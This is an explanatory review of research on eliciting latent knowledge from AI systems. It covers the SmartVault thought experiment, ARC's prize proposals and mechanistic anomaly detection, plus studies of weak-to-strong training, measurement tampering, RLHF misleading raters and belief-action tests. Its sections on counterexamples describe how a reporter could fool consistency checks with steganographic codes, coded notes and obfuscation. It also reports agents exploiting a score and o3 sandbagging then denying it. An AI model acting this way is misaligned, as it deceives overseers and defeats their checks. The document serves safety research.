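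The diamond looks safe if either event happens. Call the predictor's probability of this A and the human one H:

A = P_AI(looks safe | X) = 0.49 + 0.01 − 0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 50%

H = P_H(looks safe | X) = 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 2%

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, which are 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond, and 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%, for both.

The human simulator gets the video from the predictor, and in half the cases with X the video shows a diamond. A person would infer that the vault had either tampered with the camera or stopped the robber, and would give each a probability of 0.01 / 0.02, or 50%. In the other half of the cases the pedestal is empty, and neither event took place. Over all the cases, the simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time. For a video that shows a diamond, the probability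 that both happened is 0.0001 / 0.02, or 0.5%. Christiano and colleagues give this figure, which falls to about 0.25% over all the cases. Either figure is far below the 6% expected from two independent events with probabilities of 25%.

The correlation arises because a person who has explained the diamond by one event no longer needs the other. Under these assumptions, its size depends only on A and H:

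P(both) / [P(tampering) × P(safe)] = H / A

Here the ratio is 0.04, so the simulator reports the two events together one twenty-fifth as often as it would if they were independent. They would look independent only if people predicted the video as well as the AI does. If people expected the diamond to look safe in 75% of cases and it looked safe in only 25%, the simulator would report both events together three times as often as if they were independent.

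Developers could ask the reporter about X, tampering, the diamond and the video on many inputs, and count how often each of the 16 combinations of answers occurs. The counts would also show whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond looks safe, and so which kind of correlation to penalise. A real vault might have the resources to tamper or to stop the robber but not both, which would make the two events negatively correlated. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator would still report a more negative correlation than the translator whenever A is greater than H. But developers see only one reporter's answers, so they would have to judge how much of the reported correlation was real.

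### Learning to look consistent

A bad reporter can pass this check by starting with the human simulator's answers, searching for features like X that would produce a suspicious correlation, and shifting the answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the video. The last row of the table gives a constructed example.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
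|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% | 6% |
| Simulator that hides the correlation | 29.3% | 29.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The adjusted reporter reports both events in 8.6% of cases and exactly one in another 41.4%, so the diamond still appears in half the videos. Its answers now look independent, but it reports a safe diamond 29 times as often as it should. If it shifted its answers further, it could appear more consistent than the direct translator. Ideally the direct translator would have the lowest possible penalty, but this is hard to arrange because people's beliefs about the world contain systematic errors, so true answers will sometimes conflict with them.

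The adjustment also takes computation, because the reporter has to compute whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of seeing a diamond when X is present. It could do this by running the predictor on several inputs, but that might take more computation than direct translation. Christiano and colleagues suggest using a model of intermediate size instead. If the human Bayes net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, then a thousand runs of the intermediate model would take a 500-millionth of the computation of one predictor run. This assumes that a model barely larger than the human one would capture the effect of repeated memory access, which seems optimistic for the reporter.

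Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from watertight, and they think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large advantage. They still expect that there is always a way to cheat, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, several stories are often consistent with the evidence, and people choose between them partly by preferring simple ones.

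### The contest of 2022

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ways to elicit latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal won a prize if it overcame every counterexample the Center had listed so far. A winning proposal could still fail, and the Center found a new counterexample for each of the main families of prize-winning proposals.

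Sam Marks won a prize for a strategy that compares answers across similar situations. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond. On the first attempt this takes one second, on the next half a second, and so on until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The direct translator reports a theft every time, while the human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe. Developers could penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

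It is hard to measure how much the world has changed. Developers could compare the predictor's activations, but a predictor might represent the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes little of the text but describes a very different world. The translator's answers would then change abruptly too. Even in a predictor that tracks physical quantities, a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later.

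Other entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same, as the translator's do. But a reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then uses the seed to choose one.

This reward could go badly wrong in the example with feature X. When a plan has X and the diamond looks safe, a person considers tampering about 50% likely. A reporter that in effect tossed a coin would match this probability, and its answers would vary by a full bit, the most possible for a yes-or-no question. The translator would report tampering in about 99% of these cases, so its answers would vary by less than a tenth of a bit and it would earn less reward than the coin-tossing reporter.

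Some entrants tried to recognise the simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. For example, developers could train another model to predict what people will do from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if the predictions are accurate. They could use questions that people are unsure about, which the training set leaves out, to distinguish predicting people from answering well. The Center's counterexample is an obfuscated simulator, whose computation is so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another task. Many researchers think that a very strong form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. It would hide everything about a program except the output it gives for each input. Like the obfuscated version of the memorising simulator, such a simulator could still be simpler than the translator.

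### Making the answers useful to another model

Random answers earn a reward for variety, but they may be of little use. Many of the prize-winning proposals therefore rewarded the reporter when a second model could use its answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, forecasting future observations or defending the sensors. A reporter that used the predictor's state as a random seed would transmit some information about that state, but a model with limited computing power might not be able to decode it.

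Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar built this idea into the predictor itself. One part of their system understands the situation, and a second part forecasts the video. The second part can learn about the situation only by asking the first part questions in ordinary language, which creates an information bottleneck. If the first part answers by simulating a person, it leaves out whatever people would not have worked out, and the forecasts get worse. Training for accurate forecasts therefore favours answers that translate what the first part understands, as long as some of the training videos require more than human understanding to predict.

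The two parts might instead develop a code (steganography). A reporter can carry information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Twenty arbitrary yes-or-no answers about the far side of the moon can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million states. The forecasting part could also ask what the input was and then do all the work itself. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalising long or unpredictable answers, and questions that do not sound human. They concede that this does not prevent steganography in general and could make the predictions worse.

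The Alignment Research Center gave only honourable mentions to proposals that such simple codes would defeat. The proposals that won prizes restricted the answers or required them to be consistent, so that a reporter could not make up each one separately. For these the Center assumed a subtler code, in which the reporter conveys its message by choosing one complete, coherent situation that fits the video. If people think that somebody may have tampered with the camera, a great many situations fit, and even the answer about tampering becomes part of the message. The Center was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently and counted it as a substantial further assumption, which makes this objection weaker than the one about the moon.

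*ELK Proposal* would instead run part of the predictor's computation through a model of a human mind. The predictor does some initial computation, and an encoder writes the result into the human model. The human model processes it, a decoder passes its conclusions back, and the predictor finishes the forecast. The encoder then writes the predictor's final state into the human model, and the reporter reads the answers from there. Developers freeze the human model during training so that it cannot adapt to the predictor. They hope that the human model will help the predictor most when the encoder gives it an accurate description of the situation.

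An encoder that only worked out what a person would believe from the video would not help the human model, and the forecasts would be worse. An encoder might also translate honestly while the predictor was still working, then simulate a person when answering questions. *ELK Proposal* tries to prevent this by varying when the human model takes over and for how long, so that the encoder cannot tell whether it is being used for forecasting or for answering questions.

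Evan Hubinger found a counterexample in which the encoder shows the human model footage from extra cameras that do not exist, computed from everything the predictor has worked out. In the training cases this footage would be accurate and help with the forecast. But a sufficiently good trick could make the imaginary footage look normal as well as the real footage, and the human model would then believe that the diamond was safe. A reader commented that the encoder need not explain anything. It could show the human model several video clips and have it pick the most realistic, or exploit the human model's reactions in ways unrelated to their meaning. The proposal's author agreed that this would happen with the current design, and gave a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

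The Alignment Research Center objected to a similar prize entry with the following example. If the predictor needs the result of some calculation, it can describe an imaginary room where a computer is running that calculation, and make the room's future depend on the result. A model that reasons as a person would will then do the calculation to predict what happens in the room. The predictor makes very good use of the human model this way, even though the description has almost nothing to do with the vault.

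Several other ideas rewarded the simulator. If developers reward answers that help people predict the rest of the video, the simulator does very well because it has access to the predicted video and describes a world that works as people expect. Selecting reporters that agree with one another helps only if some of them are already translators, and training that tends to produce simulators will produce many that agree.

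One proposal labels each training answer with a number n for the quality of the evaluator, then asks the model for the answer of a much better evaluator than any in the data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* relies on a similar extrapolation. The Center is concerned that the model will infer a reason for a number it has never seen. If the training evaluators are numbered from 1 to 10 and somebody asks for number 1,000, the most likely explanation may be a typing error, much as luck seemed to explain how the operator hit on the transistor attack.

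### Editing the predictor's state

Abram Demski's prize entry tests a reporter on situations that people specify but could not have devised themselves. A developer starts with a case in which the diamond is safe and has the reporter find the smallest change to the predictor's state that would make it answer no to "Is the diamond there?" The system makes the change and recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on it. The reporter then answers questions about the new state with no memory of having suggested the change, and the developer judges whether the answers are plausible.

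The most revealing request is for a state in which a thief has taken the diamond but the predicted video has not changed. The developer knows that the diamond is gone because they requested that state. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer lacks this information and answers that the diamond is safe. The developer chooses the outcome and the reporter works out how the predictor would represent it, so the developer can label the case without understanding it. By contrast, when operators label their own attacks, training can include only attacks that people can devise.

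A pure human simulator might fail even sooner. Its answers depend only on the video and the actions, so it cannot change a yes to a no unless the video or the actions change. Its smallest edit would probably put an empty pedestal in the video, and the developer would see that this was not the edit they asked for.

An honest reporter could also have trouble making a clean edit. Clean edits are easiest if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, but a predictor might store the diamond's location in different variables each time. An edit could then have side effects, or leave a state that makes no sense, with the diamond gone and no sign that anybody took it. Honest answers about such a state would seem implausible, and training would penalise them. A dishonest reporter could benefit from side effects. It could make a larger edit than necessary so that the theft shows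 up in the video, and simulating a person would then give the right answers. Developers could penalise large edits, but the reporter might still gain more from them than it lost to the penalty.

A simulator tailored to the test is harder to deal with. Suppose the reporter always checks one part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, it simulates an ordinary observer. If somebody has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded note, such as "the diamond is gone", and simulates a person who has been told this. Writing the note is then the smallest edit that produces the required answer, because it changes much less than a realistic theft would. The reporter answers consistently throughout the test, but in real use there is no note, so it reports what a fooled observer would believe.

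Developers could add random noise to the edited state to erase any note, but a note repeated in many places would survive. For example, if noise flips each copy of a one-bit note 10% of the time, the majority of 101 copies will almost always be correct. Noise might also disturb the translator's answers more than the simulator's. Adding a penalty for the number of changes would limit the repetition, but if the predictor spreads its knowledge over many variables, even a repeated note could take fewer changes than a real edit. Developers could also have a different reporter answer the questions, in the hope that it cannot read the note, but reporters trained in the same way might well learn the same code.

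All these codes arise because training rewards the reporter for passing the test. If developers kept the test out of training and used it only once, as a final audit, training would no longer give the reporter that reward for writing notes. The test would become less reliable if they kept training new reporters until one passed.

### Why a reporter is consistent

Two reporters can pass the same consistency checks for different reasons. For example, people believe that a diamond in the room will probably still be there a minute later, and both the direct translator and the human simulator may give answers that fit this belief. Christiano and colleagues hoped to tell the two reporters apart by examining why their answers fit it.

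They thought of a reason as a way to verify that a pattern holds. One can always do this by running the whole computation on many inputs. But if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes" and another "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", a strong connection between the two explains the pattern much more briefly. Developers could prefer short explanations, and also ones that rely on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter.

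They could also treat the reason as evidence that the reporter has matched the predictor's variables to the right human concepts. Suppose only one reporter in a million does so, and a particular reason is a billion times more likely to be found for such a reporter than for any other. Finding it would raise the odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of a correct match. If the reporter contains machinery that searches for consistent stories, its consistency is unsurprising, so the odds barely change. Any trick that made a bad reporter look consistent would itself be part of the reason, which makes this check hard to get round.

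In November 2022, the Alignment Research Center turned the idea into a research plan called mechanistic anomaly detection. The method tests whether the diamond appears in a new predicted video for the same reason as in training cases without tampering. Developers using it would not need a reporter that can answer questions of every kind.

One of the Center's test problems uses the Game of Life. A sensor at position (25, 25) detects a live cell, and 200 steps later another at (75, 75) does the same. In every training case this happens because one glider has travelled diagonally between them. In a new case, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensors record the same thing, but the normal explanation no longer applies.

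The plan covers even a theft in which a robber replaces the diamond between two frames with an atom-for-atom copy. A diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. After the swap, the arrangement is the same but has not been stable, so the diamond looks the same for a different reason. In the Alignment Research Center's view, if the diamond kept appearing for exactly the normal reason, it would be fair to say that nobody had stolen it.

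Nobody expects to prove that diamonds stay put when the predictor is complex, so the Center looked for a weaker kind of explanation. It is similar to the estimates mathematicians make by assuming that two quantities are unrelated until somebody shows a connection. The Center's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes the problem of making such reasoning precise. AXRP explained in 2023 that the Center hoped solving this problem would give a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

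Researchers have already tried simpler detectors that don't need the definition. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested several on language models that had been given odd behaviours. It concludes that the methods may be good enough when little is at stake. The detectors did well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. The owner of the SmartVault needs much more than that, but the paper tested only existing detectors, not the kind of explanation the Center is looking for.

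### Estimating behaviour without sampling it

*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that the Center moved to in 2025. A good explanation of a network should let someone estimate how the network behaves on average at least as well as they could by running it on random inputs. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only if three independent things happen, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random trials to see all three happen together. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million trials in total.

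The Center calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. Running a network M on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of Var(M) / N, where Var(M) measures how much the output varies. The conjecture is that for any type of network, given a suitable explanation of its structure, some method can achieve

expected squared error ≤ Var(M) / N

in about the time it takes to run M on N inputs, without assuming that the inputs it has not checked resemble those it has. An explanation could satisfy this trivially by stating the average, so the full version requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation may be as large as the network and need not make sense to people, because an algorithm will read it.

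The method is "mechanistic" because it is not allowed to assume that inputs are alike. Suppose that a rough argument gives a network's average output as 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the first hundred inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100 / 2ⁿ until an explanation connected those hundred inputs to the rest. The baseline strategy for training a reporter does assume that inputs are alike, because it relies on a reporter that is right about obvious burglaries also being right about subtle ones.

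So far the successes are mostly on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random parameters, and shows in theory and in experiments that it is substantially more efficient than sampling. The Alignment Research Center has since started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on the paper's algorithms. Random networks are a reasonable starting point, but they have no learned knowledge to elicit.

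A trained network might also hide its structure, as the obfuscated simulator does. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that no analysis of the finished parameters is guaranteed to undo this. It proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the programme closest to the original question about the diamond, but the paper lists it as optional and mostly "on the back burner", because nobody has yet stated it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

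Finding the explanations may be the hardest step. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* includes the objection that there is no obvious reason for an explanation of a model's good performance to mention that the model is scheming, meaning that it behaves well only to avoid correction. A search for explanations would have to include the scheming but leave out countless other facts that do not affect performance. A human simulator raises the same difficulty, because what it would say about undetectable tampering does not affect its answers in training. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

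Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its work as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives a less than even chance. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within six to twelve months. He still expects good explanations to let developers reward a model according to why something appears on camera, but says the Center has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanation is probably the main obstacle.

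## Do trained models copy their evaluators' mistakes?

The human simulator was originally a hypothetical model. Researchers have since trained language models on faulty labels and measured how many of the faults the models learn. Their experiments involve three failures that can produce the same answer. Suppose a model tells an engineer that a faulty login routine is correct. It may be copying an error from its training, in which engineers labelled similar routines as correct. It may be showing sycophancy, agreeing with the engineer because he or she has just said that the routine looks fine. Or it may be lying, if it has detected the fault but calls the routine correct so that the engineer will accept it.

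The answer should change with the training labels in the first case and with the engineer's opinion in the second. Showing that a model lied requires evidence of what it believes as well as what it says. A human simulator copies errors, but it counts as a failure in Christiano and colleagues' sense only if the model had the information to do better.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human evaluator with a small language model. Working at OpenAI, they trained this "teacher" on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger "student" on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their score is

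performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets 75% right scores 0.5, and one that copies its teacher exactly scores 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students trained to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer usually recovered only about a tenth of it.

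The students did better than their teachers, but they also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. The real students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, so some of their mistakes were the same. Two models that find a yes-or-no question hard may both get it wrong independently, so this alone does not prove copying. The change in accuracy during training is better evidence. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

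Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues doubt it will last, because their students had no special training in predicting small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. To see what happens when imitation is easy, they added the teacher's answer to every question as somebody's opinion and asked what the student thought. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

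This comes close to a direct test of the human simulator, and the students failed it almost completely. But the teacher's answer appeared in the question as an opinion, so the students could have learned to agree with whoever was speaking. The experiment cannot distinguish that from copying the teacher.

Another of their experiments compared systematic mistakes with random slips. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the features that a language model extracts from science questions. The teacher used only some of the features. The student learned from the teacher's labels and used all the features, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly, and it did little better than the teacher. The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with correct labels, flipping enough at random to match the teacher's accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. The difference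 in results depended on whether the student could predict the mistakes.

The most successful remedy was an extra "confidence" loss, which trains the student towards a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

The weight α rises to 0.75 for the largest students, which lets them keep a confident answer when the teacher disagrees. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when the question contained the teacher's answer, this method recovered only 4.6% of the gap on average. The method rewards confidence, and a student can also be confident when it is predicting what its teacher will say.

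Burns and colleagues also tried something close to the baseline strategy, training models on correct answers to easy cases only. Models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as without this training, or slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well across the full range of difficulty. The training answers contained no mistakes to copy, so the chess result shows that a model can fail on hard cases without simulating anybody.

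### Which mistakes a student inherits

Theorists have since worked out when a student copies a mistake, at least for simple learners. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that are linear, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two resulting students. In their main case, the teacher's error splits into a part e₁ that the student can represent and a part e₂ that it cannot:

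teacher's squared error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's squared error = ‖e₁‖² + A

A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student copies all of e₁ and filters out e₂. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A teacher's accuracy therefore does not determine how much of its error a student will copy.

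If the same holds for large neural networks, it is a problem for reporters, because a reporter that can represent everything a person might conclude from a video can also represent the person's mistakes. Li and Cai also prove that unlimited unlabelled data cannot always show which teacher to trust. They construct two situations that look identical without correct labels but require opposite choices.

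Other work tries to explain why students do not simply copy their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into three kinds: the student can represent more than the teacher, developers regularise it differently, or they stop training early. It then examines how the number of teacher-labelled examples affects a student with none of these advantages. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training a strong model for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already pointed out that a student with unlimited labels and nothing to stop it from fitting them would copy its teacher perfectly. Some of the good results may therefore depend on the student not having fully fitted its labels.

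In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was an older Qwen model with half a billion. Two human researchers first spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across all the agents, and recovered 97%. Their work cost about $18,000.

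That is a very large improvement on this task, but it may be weak evidence about other tasks. Anthropic notes that the agents exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected, and The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production. The agents could also check their progress against a score computed from correct answers, which nobody will have for questions that people cannot answer.

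### Predicting the sensors or reporting the diamond

The teacher in these experiments is a model that makes errors because its ability is limited, whereas the labels in the SmartVault are wrong because something has interfered with the sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this second kind of error. In the simplest, the vault is a list in a short Python program and starts with a diamond in it. Pieces of code act as a robber and a protector. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond".

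In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code has already fixed the shine and the description. All three measurements then indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. Training includes 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 10% are fake positives and 40% are real positives. Developers know the measurements for every program, but not which untrusted positives are fake.

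The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor about its profits, texts altered according to a list of rules, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

On the diamond data, four methods beat simple ones such as training only on the trusted cases, though none scored perfectly. On the stories, some detectors trained on the trusted cases scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually rated the fakes as more genuine. A detector trained on the true answers was almost perfect on the same stories, so the model did contain the information needed to identify the fakes, but the detectors trained on the trusted cases had learned the wrong distinction. For the programs with tests, no method came close to a detector trained on the true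 answers.

These datasets show whether a model has learned to predict faulty measurements instead of the facts. They cannot detect flattery because no user expresses an opinion, and they cannot detect lying because the researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves. The program dataset is closest to everyday work, but it shows the model the test cases in advance, which Roger and colleagues call very unrealistic. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues asked for more benchmarks of this type to test proposed solutions to ELK.

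### Learning to persuade the rater

Developers usually train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

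The researchers used two different reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. For the other task, writing programs, they used a DeepSeek model of the same size. Then 35 people judged the answers about stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

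| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the proportion of correct answers, but it made the models' wrong answers more convincing, even though the people judging programs spent slightly longer on them than before.

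The programs are the most relevant to the human simulator. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because people in their pilot study often judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but often failed the evaluator's first test. Training also made the programs harder to read, so people relied more on their tests.

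Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the published code. The code cut the stories so short that, in roughly 86–88% of cases, the information needed to answer the question was missing. The reward models received none of the story. When they reran the experiment, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

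The original first author replied that earlier human judges had not seen the whole story either. Those judges could not check the answers, which is the situation ELK is about. But the model had not read the relevant part of the story either, so it had no knowledge to withhold. Its invented evidence shows that training rewarded persuasion, but does not show that the model knew the truth.

The result for programs is harder to dismiss. The code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or repeat the study with human judges. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how far ordinary RLHF produces that effect. The experiment can detect a model that has learned what raters overlook, but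 not one that flatters them, because the judges did not give the model their opinions. It also did not measure what the model believed.

### Asking for a better evaluator than any in training

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) includes two small tests of its method. The method labels each training answer with its evaluator and later prompts the model for the answer a better evaluator would approve.

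The first experiment used political bias. The researchers had Claude write responses from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and trained copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on them. They labelled the responses with the correct viewpoint for some copies, with a random one for others, and not at all for the rest. They then asked each copy for "UNBIASED" responses, a label absent from the training data, on 1,350 new pairs of prompts from opposite political sides. Another Claude model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed for copies trained with correct labels, compared with 49.4% for random labels and 49.8% for no labels.

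But the same Llama model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the damage that the biased data would otherwise have done. An unbiased response also lies between the training viewpoints, and the model had already learned fairly well what "unbiased" meant. Although the label was new, the model did not have to outperform the best evaluator in its training data.

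The second test measured flattery. A user proposes the answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judges whether it is right. The evaluator has a suggestibility s, which the prompt gives as a percentage. When the user is wrong, the basic rewards are

"incorrect" earns 1

"correct" earns s

The researchers trained models with values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, then asked for answers to suit an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.6% with random labels and 47.9% with no labels. Accuracy rose from around 50% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over runs with very different results. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model.

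The setting of 0% lies well outside the training range, but training had already rewarded the behaviour it calls for. Whenever s is below 1, answering "incorrect" earns more for a wrong sum, so the model was rewarded for honest answers across the lower half of the training range and only had to keep giving them at lower values. A test closer to ELK would use evaluators who all made the same mistake and see whether the model corrected it when asked for a better evaluator's answer. The two experiments show that a model can learn to separate its evaluators' biases from its task, but since neither included such a test, they leave open whether it can be more accurate than the best of its evaluators.

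### Whether models act on the beliefs they state

Lies are harder to study because nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. One method is to compare what a model says with what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked each model to diagnose the same patient as ill or healthy, or to decline to give a diagnosis.

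Their main test is conditional independence. If the stated probability p contains everything the model used to judge whether the patient is ill, its action a should add no further information:

P(ill | p, a) = P(ill | p)

Suppose a model assigns each of 90 patients a 30% chance of illness, and 27 of them turn out to be ill. It diagnoses 30 of the 90 as ill, and 15 of those 30 really are, compared with 12 of the other 60. Its diagnoses separate patients with a 50% risk from those with a 20% risk, so they contain information about who is ill that its 30% estimates leave out. This test requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

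Another test checks whether the model's actions follow its beliefs. As its stated probability of illness rises, the model should move towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. If nothing is known about a roughly rational agent's preferences, the two tests together capture everything that outside observation can show about whether the agent could hold the stated beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the conditional-independence test, though most of the failures were small. Using the action as well as the stated probability to predict illness reduced the error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. Only one combination clearly failed the second test.

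A model can fail without hiding anything. A model that rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10% will also reveal extra information through its actions. Because the two questions come in separate conversations, a model may also reason its way to a different belief in each.

Smolin and Wilder (2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*) give a reason to take the last possibility seriously. They had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

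Their main experiment asked whether a single number could stand for a model's belief. They put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how social science experiments would turn out. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. A statistical model then inferred one hidden number z between 0 and 1 for each case and used it to predict answers it had not seen. For a yes-or-no decision, it assumed that

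log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, predictions based on z ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of these models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of this improvement over guessing. Weaker models were less consistent, often needing a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

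This is good evidence that capable models usually act on something close to the beliefs they state, at least in single decisions where they have no evident reason to mislead. But a human simulator could pass both tests. If a reporter always stated and acted on what a person would believe about the diamond, all of its answers could be predicted from one number, and observing its actions would add nothing. The tests are useful when a model uses better information to act than to answer. For example, the vault might keep choosing plans that involve tampering while reporting the same low probability of tampering for them as for other plans. Even then, the conditional-independence test requires someone to find out what really happened in a sample of cases.

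Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could lie and still pass their tests by choosing actions that match its false statements.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving a model the knowledge themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to keep secrets in three settings, while another model acts as an auditor and tries to uncover them. Because the researchers know each secret, they can tell whether the model is withholding it and whether the auditor has found it. The paper also cites a less artificial case, in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional evaluation and then denied it.

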